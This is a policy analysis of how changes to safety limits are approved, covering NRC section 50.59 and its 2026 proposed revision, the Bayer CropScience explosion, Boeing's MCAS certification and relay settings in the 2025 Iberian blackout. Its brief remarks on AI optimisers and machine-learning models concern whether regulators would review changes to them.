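Passing this screening does not prove that a change is safe. *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024), guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, explains that section 50.59 only determines who has to approve a change. The operator's engineers still have to check that it will work.

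Suppose an operator wants to let an isolation valve take longer to close, and the closing time appears only in the safety analysis report. In one accident, the slower valve would raise the calculated radiation dose at the site boundary from 3 to 4 rem, against a legal limit of 25. Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC treats an increase as minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the limit. A tenth of the gap is 2.2 rem here, so the 1 rem increase is minimal. If the slower valve has no other effect on safety, the change passes and the operator can go ahead.

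The guidance also sets a lower dose ceiling for many kinds of accident, often about a quarter of the legal limit. Without that ceiling, five changes that each used a full tenth of the remaining margin below the legal limit would raise the dose from 3 rem to about 12, even though each counted as minimal.

Replacing old electronics with software can fail the screening. A reactor's protection system has several separate channels, so that a fault in one leaves the others working. If every channel runs the same software, a single bug could disable them all at once, called a common cause failure. According to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, such a failure could meet the sixth criterion because the safety analysis does not cover losing every channel together. The operator would need an amendment before installing the upgrade.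 An AI model copied into every channel would raise the same problem, and its errors would probably be harder to find by inspection.

Unlike the proposed rule, section 50.59 would also apply to the hypothetical vessel's AI optimiser with the trip left at 93 bar, because a fivefold increase in the expected accident rate is more than minimal.

The weakness is that operators screen their own changes. They must keep a written evaluation of each change and send the NRC a summary at least every two years, so the NRC may learn of a bad decision long after the operator has acted on it. The current criteria date from 1999, when the NRC replaced an earlier set that operators had applied inconsistently.

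The criterion on calculation methods deserves more attention because AI is likely to bring new methods. Currently, the operator may alter part of a method only if the results stay essentially the same or become more conservative. It may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the same use. Replacing a calculation in the safety analysis report with a machine-learning model would therefore normally require a license amendment, however accurate the model was.

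NRC staff explained in 1997 why an operator has to use the same valid method to analyze a plant before and after a modification. Suppose the old method predicts that the fuel's metal cladding would reach 1,100°C in an accident, and a more accurate one predicts 1,000°C for the same plant. If a modification made the cladding 60 degrees hotter, the new method would give 1,060°C. An operator who compared that with the old method's result would wrongly conclude that the modification had made the cladding cooler.

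### Approving the method instead of the number

Reactors refuel every 18 months or two years, and each load of fuel has a slightly different arrangement. That arrangement affects some limits, such as how far the control rods may be inserted or how much power one part of the core may produce. Until the late 1980s, these limits were in the technical specifications, so operators generally needed a licence amendment for every load.

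The NRC concluded that these reviews achieved little. In *Removal of Cycle-Specific Parameter Limits from Technical Specifications* (1988), known as Generic Letter 88-16, it told operators that its staff were mainly confirming that the operator had used an approved method and that the results fitted the rest of the safety analysis. The letter offered every reactor operator in the country an alternative that Oconee's operator had already proposed.

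An operator that wants to use the alternative needs one last amendment. It takes the numbers out of the technical specifications and replaces them with a duty to stay within the limits in a separate document, the Core Operating Limits Report. It also lists the approved calculation methods in the specifications. For each new load of fuel, the operator then:

- calculates the limits using those methods;
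- checks that the results satisfy every applicable limit in the safety analysis, such as those on fuel temperature and emergency cooling;
- records the values in the report before the fuel cycle starts;
- sends the report to the NRC when it issues it, along with any revisions during the cycle.

Under method approval, the operator may not exceed the values in the report, and the NRC can follow changes to them from cycle to cycle, but it no longer has to agree to them in advance. Power limits like those that constrained the Limerick reactor, where an AI model found faulty detectors, are typically set this way.

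If the regulator used method approval for the pressure vessel, it would approve the square-root formula, the 95 bar analytical limit and the rules for estimating instrument errors. The operator could then fit better instruments and move the trip from 93 to 94 bar without another review. The calculation would be correct, but it would not show that the optimiser made the plant need its trip five times as often. At an American reactor, the screening under section 50.59 should identify that increase when the operator installs the optimiser. Method approval is much safer when combined with a second procedure like this.

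The letter is a poor fit for AI that recalculates a limit continuously. A power line rated every hour would have 8,760 ratings a year, and nobody at a regulator would read each one. Under the letter, operators also identify each approved method by number, title and date. A fixed AI model could in principle be identified this way, but a retrained one would be a different method, even if it kept the same name.

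### Why the NRC stopped there

In the 1990s, an internal NRC review group recommended going further, with quicker reviews of the computer codes for new fuel loads and a way for operators to benefit from improved analyses without a licence amendment. According to NRC's *Issue 183*, staff narrowed the task to the quicker reviews and, in October 1995, published a draft that would let an operator that met certain criteria use an already approved method without first submitting a report to show that it was qualified.

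The staff then decided that reducing oversight was not justified. They were concerned that operators would misapply approved methods, and calculations were getting more complicated because operators were mixing different fuel designs in the same core. The NRC's account contains no count of past errors, so this was a judgement about risk, not a finding that the 1988 arrangement had failed. The concern is still sensible, because a user can enter the wrong data into a valid method or apply it to a core it was never meant for.

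The refusal ended in 1999, when the NRC issued a supplement that lets operators qualify themselves to use approved methods, with guidelines on staff training, written procedures and comparison calculations. These guidelines address the original worry fairly directly, because they test the people using the method. An equivalent check for an AI model might have the plant's staff run the model on cases with known answers, including some outside its valid range, to see whether they notice when to reject the result.

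### When there is no time to ask

In an emergency, obeying a technical specification could make matters worse. Section 50.54(x) therefore lets the operator depart from its licence if it must act immediately to protect the public and sees no adequate way to do so within the rules. A member of staff with a senior reactor operator's licence must approve the action first, and the operator must tell the NRC as soon as practical, within an hour at most. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) includes this permission among the conditions of every power reactor's operating licence.

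The NRC can also agree not to enforce a limit for a short time. Suppose a pump breaks down, the technical specifications allow 72 hours to repair it before the reactor must shut down, and the repair will take 80. Shutting down carries some risk because it changes the reactor's temperature and pressure. The operator can ask for eight more hours, but must show that the extra time would not endanger the public. If the NRC agrees, it issues a notice of enforcement discretion. The limit stays in the licence, and an operator that needs a lasting change still has to apply for an amendment.

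The proposed rule has no equivalent of either exception. If it were read literally, staff facing an unforeseen accident would have to leave a harmful trip in place until a reviewer had accepted a safety case.

### What the 2026 proposal would change

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations within 18 months. By March 2026, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 rule changes, three of them complete. The NRC's draft *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025) would also loosen screening for some new designs. Operators of certain reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant could replace the criteria in section 50.59 with a set based more on calculated risk, but each would need an exemption to do so.

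The July 2026 proposal would also affect existing reactors. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the agency's announcement that the proposed rule "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). The rule's text is more restrained about operating limits than his statement suggests.

| Provision | Now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specifications (50.36) | The licence contains the main limits | No amendment to this section |
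| Frequency and likelihood criteria (50.59) | Operators mostly use engineering judgement | Operators may also use calculated risk |
| Calculation methods (50.59) | Most departures need a licence amendment | No amendment if the operator follows an approved programme for checking models |
| Emergency departures (50.54(x)) | Allowed under strict conditions | No amendment to this paragraph |

The first change to section 50.59 would let an operator use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the core or release radioactivity. If the calculated increase in risk was small enough, it would count as minimal under the first two criteria. The NRC would need to have already accepted the risk model for an earlier application, and the operator's change would have to preserve safety margins and layers of protection. The new paragraph does not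 itself put a number on "minimal" or require the operator to add up the effects of earlier changes. Another part of the proposal would require operators applying for certain changes related to emergency cooling to report the cumulative risk.

This would not help the software upgrade that failed the sixth criterion, because calculated risk would count only towards the first two criteria. The NRC specifically asked the public whether the new wording was adequate for plants that have adopted digital systems, so it is evidently unsure itself.

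The second change matters more for AI. An operator could set up a programme to check its models by testing whether the software solves its equations correctly, comparing predictions with measurements, and estimating how wrong the predictions might be. Once the NRC had approved the programme for a particular use, the operator could replace a method in its safety analysis report without asking the NRC, as long as the new method passed the programme's tests. The NRC describes this as a shift from evaluating each model to evaluating the process that makes models credible. A machine-learning model might qualify if the approved programme covered it.

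The NRC argues that present rules discourage operators from adopting better tools. Many plants still rely on methods from their original safety analyses, and an operator may need an amendment to use a more accurate one. This is a real drawback, and an old method is not safer merely because the NRC once approved it. But in 1999 the NRC deliberately gave operators only a little freedom to adopt methods that produced less cautious results, and the proposal would give them much more. It would also rely more on the operator's competence, a reliance that worried NRC staff in the 1990s.

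The NRC expects the change to be particularly useful for new reactor designs, because operators could update their methods as data came in. These designs also have the least experimental data, so their early models will be the hardest to check. An approved programme would need to limit how far an operator could rely on a model until there were enough measurements to test it.

Under the proposal, an operator would still need a licence amendment to use a new method for the core operating limits, unless its licence already allowed for that method. This is because, under the 1988 arrangement, the technical specifications list the approved methods, and section 50.59 does not allow an operator to change a technical specification.

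The proposal would also let the operator of a factory-built reactor make a change without its own licence amendment if the NRC had already approved the identical change to the manufacturer's licence. The operator would first have to check that the change fitted the basis of the original approval. This could be a useful model for software suppliers whose customers run identical systems, though POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* notes that the NRC has not yet issued a manufacturing licence under Part 52 of its regulations, which now governs such licences.

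The NRC published the proposal in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 16 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Nieh told POWER that the commissioners would consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Marlin, 2026), a forum post based on a news report, gave December as the expected date. The existing criteria apply until a final rule takes effect. A second proposal, on reactor licensing, decommissioning and oversight, was open for comment until 9 November. It would also amend Part 50 of the regulations, which contains the technical specifications, the screening criteria and the emergency exception.

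## Changes approved inside the company at chemical plants and at Boeing

An American reactor operator screens each change to see whether it needs NRC approval. Federal rules let American chemical companies approve changes to their plants themselves, through a process called management of change. At aircraft makers, some employees grant approvals on the regulator's behalf. The arrangements at chemical plants and aircraft makers have both failed in well-documented ways.

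### What the chemical plant rule requires

The main federal rule is OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, regulates workplace safety. The rule dates from 1992 and covers processes that involve more than a set quantity of a dangerous chemical, such as 10,000 pounds of flammable gas. Under paragraph (l), the company needs a written procedure for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. Before any change, it must address:

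- the technical basis for the change;
- the effect on safety and health;
- any revisions to operating procedures;
- how long the change will last;
- who has to authorise it.

The company must also keep a file of process safety information, which includes the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature, pressure and flow. If a change makes the file outdated, the company must update it. A modification significant enough to alter the file also needs a pre-startup safety review, in which the company confirms that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are adequate and staff have completed their training. Raising the hypothetical vessel's trip from 93 to 94 bar would normally require all of these steps.

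The rule lets the company decide who signs. One plant might require signatures from the plant manager and a safety engineer, and another might accept a shift supervisor's. None of the signers has to be independent of the person who proposed the change. The company must audit its own compliance every three years, but the auditor only has to know the process and may be a close colleague of the people being audited.

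The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule to protect the public around a plant, and its text in J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024) has the same five considerations. Fairfax (2009), in *Management of Organizational Change*, reminded OSHA's inspectors that their agency's rule also covers changes in organisation, staffing and policy if they affect the safety of the process. A company that removed a control room post because an AI optimiser had taken over the work would therefore probably need to assess the change.

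Both rules exempt a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Without this exemption, a plant would need a safety assessment to swap a worn valve for an identical one. What the exemption covers depends on how the specification is written. If the vessel's specification calls for a pressure sensor with an error of at most 1.5 bar, installing a new sensor with an error of 0.6 bar is a replacement in kind, but raising the trip setpoint because the new sensor is more accurate is not.

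Software makes the exemption harder to apply. If the specification described the optimiser as a program that recommends temperatures and feed rates within fixed bounds, a retrained model would still fit. A manager could then call it a replacement in kind and skip the assessment, even if it pushed the vessel towards its trip far more often. A company could prevent this by naming the model version in the specification.

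### Changing or bypassing a trip

OSHA's rule also requires equipment to comply with recognised good engineering practice. For automatic trips, that mainly means IEC 61511, the international process-industry standard for safety instrumented systems, which are the sensors, logic and valves that carry out a trip. The 2004 American version, quoted in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, requires procedures to "initiate, document, review, implement and approve" changes to these systems, again exempting like-for-like replacements. ISA (2018) adopted the second edition unchanged for the United States.

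A new trip setpoint counts as a modification. Before making it, the operator must analyse its effect on safety and obtain authorisation. If the analysis shows that safety could suffer, the engineers return to the earliest stage of the design that the change affects. For the vessel, they might have to revisit the estimate of how often the plant needs its trip. The standard also requires a functional safety assessment, a formal check by a team that includes at least one senior person not involved in the work being assessed. That person is more independent than OSHA requires, but may still work for the same company.

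A bypass stops the trip from acting without changing its setpoint. Operators sometimes need one, for example to test a sensor without shutting down the plant. The standard allows a bypass if the operator analyses the hazard and arranges other protection while it is in place, such as a person watching the pressure with authority to stop the feed. According to Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, the standard's second edition specifies what operators must do to keep each safety function as reliable in service as its design requires.

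Even short bypasses matter, because trips are supposed to fail rarely. The hypothetical vessel's trip fails once in 100 demands. If staff bypass it for four days a year with no other protection, it is unavailable for a further 1.1 per cent of the time, and its chance of failure roughly doubles to 2.1 per cent. The real increase could be larger, because staff tend to bypass trips during startup, when the plant is more likely to need them.

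### Where the American rules stand

OSHA has no immediate plans to strengthen its rule. An update had reached the proposed-rule stage, but OSHA moved it back a stage in autumn 2024 and later made it a long-term action, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration publishes its latest regulatory agenda*. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* explains that OSHA does not expect to act on long-term items within 12 months.

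EPA proposed loosening its rule on 24 February 2026. The proposal would change several duties due to begin in May 2027 and bring the rule closer to OSHA's, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. States can set stricter rules. *California Board Rejects Changes to Refinery Worker Safety Rules* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports that a California board rejected changes to the state's refinery safety rules in September 2026. Refineries there must still involve workers and carry out the existing hazard reviews.

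### The bypassed interlock at Bayer CropScience

On 28 August 2008, a tank exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, after staff had bypassed a minimum temperature limit. Two workers died. Eight other people needed treatment for possible chemical exposure, and officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) is the fullest account, published by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

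The tank, called the residue treater, held 4,500 gallons. It broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. The reaction gives off heat and speeds up as the temperature and the concentration of methomyl rise. At 135°C, the methomyl broke down about as quickly as it arrived, so the tank never held much of it. In a cooler tank it would build up, and could then react all at once. An automatic lock, called an interlock, was supposed to keep the feed valve shut until the contents were hot enough.

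The original minimum had been 85°C. Early runs did not destroy enough methomyl at that temperature, so engineers raised the minimum to 135°C and added a heater. But several control room staff told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130°C. Some of them bypassed the interlock when the solvent was within five or ten degrees of the minimum and let the heat of the reaction warm it the rest of the way. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes the heater's performance as a longstanding issue.

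The shortcut had worked because the tank already held plenty of hot solvent to dilute the methomyl and absorb the heat. In August 2008, while restarting the unit with a new control system and a new tank, the staff skipped filling the tank with solvent and heating it.

| | Required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent in the tank before feeding began | About 30 per cent full | Nearly empty |
| Temperature before feeding began | 135°C | No heating; still only 60–65°C some 14 hours later |
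| Methomyl in the tank | About 0.5 per cent | An estimated 40 per cent or more |

Someone opened the feed valve by hand at about four in the morning. The night shift did not tell the day shift, so nobody took the routine sample from the tank. By about 10:24 that evening, the temperature had reached 141°C and was rising by more than two degrees a minute. The staff suspected a blocked vent, a common fault on the old tank, and sent two workers to check it. The tank burst at 10:33. Its relief system could handle only 1 or 2 per cent methomyl (the investigators' report gives both figures).

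Bayer did not put the fatal change, the interlock bypass, through its own management of change review. The company's procedure required a safety review before the bypass because it was a temporary change to a safety control. Bayer had followed the same procedure when it replaced the old steel tank with a stainless steel one, a change that the investigators found had nothing to do with the explosion.

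A review of the bypass would have forced Bayer to either fit a better heater or show that a lower minimum was safe. With a full tank of solvent, 125°C might have been acceptable. The new limit would then have explicitly required the solvent, giving staff a written reason not to feed an empty tank.

The control system was meant to stop unauthorised bypasses with a password that the control room staff did not have. Supervisors commonly stayed logged in during startups so that staff could bypass safety systems they found troublesome. A second interlock should have kept the feed valve shut until liquid was circulating, but programmers had left it bypassed too. The American version of IEC 61511 calls for locks or passwords on bypass switches, and Bayer's password met that requirement only when supervisors logged out.

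Bayer's engineers had noticed part of the problem three years earlier. In 2005, a team reviewing the unit's hazards wrote that staff could make unauthorised changes to the old control system and alter its alarm settings, but it made no recommendation. It also assumed that the temperature interlock would work, and classed a high concentration of methomyl in an earlier part of the process as having "no consequence". The team covered 37 sections of the unit in 12 days of about six hours each, roughly two hours per section. Most of the control room staff assigned to it attended for only a few hours, and the team apparently never learned about the weak heater.

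OSHA did not catch this either. It had cited Bayer in 2005 for deficient hazard analyses but never checked that the company had fully corrected them. The consequences could have been far worse, because a nearby tank stored methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. A wire-rope shield protected the tank, but the investigators thought the flying residue treater could have caused a release if it had hit the shield near the top.

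### How Boeing made MCAS more powerful

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. When the nose is high, the engines produce extra lift that pushes it higher still, and the pilot's controls feel lighter than certification rules allow. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

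In Boeing's original design, MCAS acted only in extreme manoeuvres at high speed. It required both an unusually high acceleration and a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed near a stall, and in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Air pushes less strongly on the stabiliser at low speed, so Boeing raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees per activation. It also dropped the acceleration condition, because an aircraft can approach a stall without high acceleration.

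After the second change, one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could set off MCAS. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches. If they only partly reversed each movement, the uncorrected parts would add up.

Aircraft engineers classify a failure by its worst likely effect, and the class determines how rare the failure must be. For a fleet that flies a million hours a year, the usual targets work out as follows.

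| Class | Maximum rate per flight hour | Failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion, and no single fault may cause it | 0.001 |

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which allowed the system to rely on one sensor. This classification assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. When the US House transportation committee investigated the aircraft's development, it found Boeing records of a test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

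When Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, it kept the classification because it considered high speed still the more dangerous case. That reasoning holds for one activation that the pilots quickly correct. Indonesian accident investigators later found that Boeing's simulator tests for the hazard assessment had never let MCAS move the stabiliser by the full 2.5 degrees. The US National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure behind it, which would also have shaken the pilot's control column and set off false warnings about speed and altitude.

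### What the regulator knew, and who approved the design

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, a company's own employees can check a design against the rules and approve it for the FAA. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

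Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system with a limited range and use, so the FAA paid it little attention. The inspector general found that Boeing did not submit certification documents detailing the increase in MCAS's power. FAA test pilots and flight test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not. An international panel of aviation regulators similarly concluded that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another.

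In the same month that Boeing extended MCAS, its chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about the expanded function. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

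The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. One of its sensors read about 21 degrees too high, and the crew had countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after take-off, killing 157. Its crew had cut the power to the stabiliser motor, as Boeing had advised after the first accident, but could not turn the stabiliser by hand against the force of the air. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

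Investigators blamed the crashes on more than the approval process. The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, including the miscalibrated sensor, poor maintenance records and the missing information about MCAS. Ethiopian investigators attributed the second crash to repeated MCAS commands, but American and French investigators thought the Ethiopian report gave too little weight to the crew's actions. The House committee linked the crashes to the approval process most directly, blaming faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by the company and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

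Regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing redesigned MCAS. The system now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Boeing could have adopted all three measures in 2016, and a catastrophic classification would have required some protection against a single faulty sensor.

### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but altered its terms:

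- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and must report later design changes to it.
- The FAA must review the assumptions about pilots' behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature.
- The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf.
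- Managers may not interfere with those employees' work for the FAA.

The duty to disclose design changes most closely addresses what went wrong with MCAS. Boeing would now have to report an increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees even if its engineers thought the change was minor. The ban on interference responds to another finding of the House committee. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees with delegated powers who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure.

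The Act could not prevent people from making unrecorded changes. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel's bolts for a repair without making the record that would have prompted an inspection. Boeing, like Bayer, had a procedure for such changes, but nobody started it.

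### What internal approval gains, and where it fails

Internal approval is fast. A chemical plant can assess a small setpoint change within days, whereas EDF waited about fourteen months for permission to run Reactor 3 at Hunterston B again. Delay can be dangerous if the change corrects a fault, because the plant must shut down or keep running with the wrong setting.

Internal approval also puts the decision close to the people who know the plant. Control room staff at Institute knew that the heater could not reach 135°C. An outside reviewer working from the documents would not have known this, but neither did the company's own hazard team. This knowledge helps only if the people who have it take part in the review and can admit to a shortcut without being punished.

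The most practical argument for letting companies approve their own changes is that there are too many for a regulator to review properly. Contra Costa County in California runs one of the strongest local programmes, in which county engineers audit refineries and chemical plants every three years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that the county spent 4,400 hours on the programme in 2008, when it covered seven plants, or about 630 hours per plant. If each plant made 600 changes a year, the same staff could spend about an hour on each and would have no time for anything else.

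The county's record suggests that outsiders can be useful without approving every change. Major accidents and releases at the plants fell from 11 in 2001 to none in 2009, although there was no comparison group and other improvements may explain part of the fall. Companies paid less than $440,000 in fees in 2008. After the Bayer explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Bayer CropScience Pesticide Waste Tank Explosion* recommended that West Virginia create its own programme, in which plants would submit their hazard evaluations and safety plans for approval and officials could demand modifications.

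The main weakness of internal approval is that the party that wants a change also decides how serious it is. Boeing needed MCAS to get the 737 MAX certified, and its engineers judged the larger movement no more dangerous. At Institute, the staff who wanted to restart the unit treated the bypass as routine. As with offshore operators, a wrong judgement can keep a change from reaching the people who would have objected.

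Companies and regulators can reduce this problem without sending every change for outside review. Someone who does not report to the project could classify the changes and check a random sample of those that others have called minor. A control system could automatically report every bypass to a person outside the unit. Regulators could also set triggers for review that leave no room for judgement, such as any increase in how far software can move a flight control.

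A trigger like that would have applied to the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but not to Boeing's removal of the acceleration condition, which changed no limit and left MCAS dependent on a single sensor.

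## Protection settings on power grids and the Iberian blackout of 2025

Bayer and Boeing each set limits for equipment they controlled. On a power grid, thousands of companies and households own equipment that disconnects automatically at a set value, and each disconnection changes the conditions for everyone else. On 28 April 2025, a rapid series of disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal.

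### How equipment disconnects itself

Protective relays can respond to the voltage or frequency at one point on the grid as well as to current, sometimes after a delay. Excessive voltage can break down insulation. Frequency is normally 50 cycles a second in Europe. It falls when customers use more power than generators supply, and turbines can be damaged if it deviates too far from normal.

When one line trips, its current shifts to other lines. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how a broken wire tripped a 400 kV line. Generation in one part of the system then fell unexpectedly, and the remaining lines became increasingly overloaded.

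High voltage spreads through reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it, including lightly loaded lines, raises the voltage. If a power plant that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects because the voltage is too high, the voltage rises further and may cause the next plant to disconnect.

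An overvoltage setting has to be low enough to protect the plant's equipment and high enough to keep the plant connected through disturbances that the grid needs it to survive. Setting the hypothetical pressure vessel's trip too cautiously mainly reduces production, but on a grid, an overly cautious trip can help cause a blackout. An owner choosing alone has a reason to set the trip too low, because the owner pays for a burnt-out transformer while everyone shares the cost of a blackout.

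### How little margin Spain had

A panel of 49 grid and regulatory experts, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary, investigated the blackout. The panel's slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), list one of the causes as the small margin between Spain's upper voltage limit and the voltage at which generators disconnected.

| Voltage on the 400 kV network | What applied |
|---|---|
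| 420 kV | Upper operating limit in Portugal and most of Europe |
| 435 kV | Upper operating limit in Spain; some plants had to stay connected only up to here |
| 440 kV | Plants under a 2020 order had to stay connected for at least 60 minutes |
| 480 kV | Highest brief overvoltage that plants under the 2020 order had to withstand |

According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a plant's commissioning date determined whether the 435 or the 440 kV requirement applied to it. For some plants, then, the grid could legally operate up to the voltage at which they were allowed to disconnect.

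Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, argues in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that these figures were minimum requirements and that owners should not have used them as relay settings. A relay needs a margin above the required voltage, typically more than 2 per cent, and a suitable delay. For a plant with the 435 kV requirement, a 2 per cent margin would put the setting at about 444 kV. If the owner set the relay at exactly 435 kV and the instrument read 1 per cent high, the plant would disconnect at a true voltage of about 431 kV. Some American nuclear plants had made a similar mistake by setting trips exactly at the legal limit.

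### The morning of 28 April

Voltages began to swing noticeably at about 10:30. Shortly after 11:00, railway transformers at two substations in Zaragoza province disconnected, although the grid voltage was within its limits. Red Eléctrica later described the disconnections as a prelude to what might have happened elsewhere.

Power flows and voltages oscillated strongly during two periods between 12:03 and 12:22. Grid staff reconnected lines and cut exports, which calmed the oscillations but raised voltages because each line then carried less power. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had pulled voltages down. Staff had to reconnect the reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Red Eléctrica had requested a gas-fired plant in the south to help control voltage, but it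 could not be ready before 14:00.

In the minute after 12:32, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules, they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so they absorbed less as their output fell. Smaller generators and changes in local demand accounted for a further loss of about 525 MW. Three groups of disconnections followed.

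| Time | Lost generation | Voltage on the 400 kV network |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW near Granada | 417.9 kV |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW at two substations in Badajoz | Last readings of about 430 to 434 kV at one substation |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 MW in five provinces | Rose above 435 kV |

The voltage readings for Granada and Badajoz come from ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), slides on the panel's earlier factual report. At 12:33:19, about 22 seconds after the Granada trip, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected two seconds later, and by 12:33:24 the system had collapsed.

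The grid's automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the blackout. As the grid lost generation, its frequency fell, so relays disconnected pumps and customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. Disconnecting customers also raised the voltage, and high voltage was already causing generators to disconnect. Engineers had chosen the relay settings to handle a shortage of power. The panel recommended new defences against fast voltage changes.

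### The relay near Granada

The first large trip shows how a relay's effect can change while its setting stays the same. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025) puts the setting at 242.5 kV, apparently with no time delay. The relay measured voltage on the 220 kV side of a transformer that connected wind and solar plants to the 400 kV grid. When it recorded 242.97 kV, it disconnected all of the plants.

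The grid was at about 418 kV, which should have produced only 230 kV at the relay at the transformer's nominal ratio. At that ratio, 242.5 kV on the lower side corresponds to 242.5 × 400/220, or about 441 kV on the grid, which looks just barely compliant.

Red Eléctrica suspects the tap changer, a device that adjusts a transformer's ratio in steps. It may have been set to boost the 220 kV side after the earlier low voltages, then responded too slowly when the grid voltage rose. If both readings were right, the ratio was about 6 per cent above nominal, so the same relay setting corresponded to only about 417 kV on the grid, some 24 kV lower than before. A record of relay settings would not have shown the change, and the proposed rule would not have required a review.

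This explanation is plausible but unproven. The owner told the government's committee that the relay was set correctly and had worked as it should, but the owner had no precise record of the tap positions. Other recordings from the site showed no voltage above 108 per cent of nominal, or about 238 kV. If those recordings are correct, the relay acted too early even by its own setting.

### Which plants left too soon

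Red Eléctrica called five of the trips inappropriate: the one near Granada, two in Badajoz, one in Seville and one in Cáceres. The Cáceres trip is the clearest case because the owner itself reported a voltage below the 253 kV that plants on the 220 kV network had to withstand for an hour.

The evidence for the other trips is weaker. In Seville, Red Eléctrica recorded 437.9 kV just before the trip. The trip was too early if the plant had the 440 kV requirement, but not if it had the 435 kV requirement. The Government of Spain found a distorted voltage signal there and could not tell whether a measurement fault had set off the relay. For one of the Badajoz trips, the owner reported more than 440 kV, but a calculation from a nearby Red Eléctrica instrument gave 432 kV.

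The panel's final report, published in March 2026, confirmed that early disconnection was a wider problem. At least ten trips broke the applicable requirements, according to Digital Substation. Some owners had set relays to trip below the required voltages, and others had set them to trip instantly. Enlit World reports that some relays also measured voltage away from the point where the plant joined the grid, as the one near Granada did.

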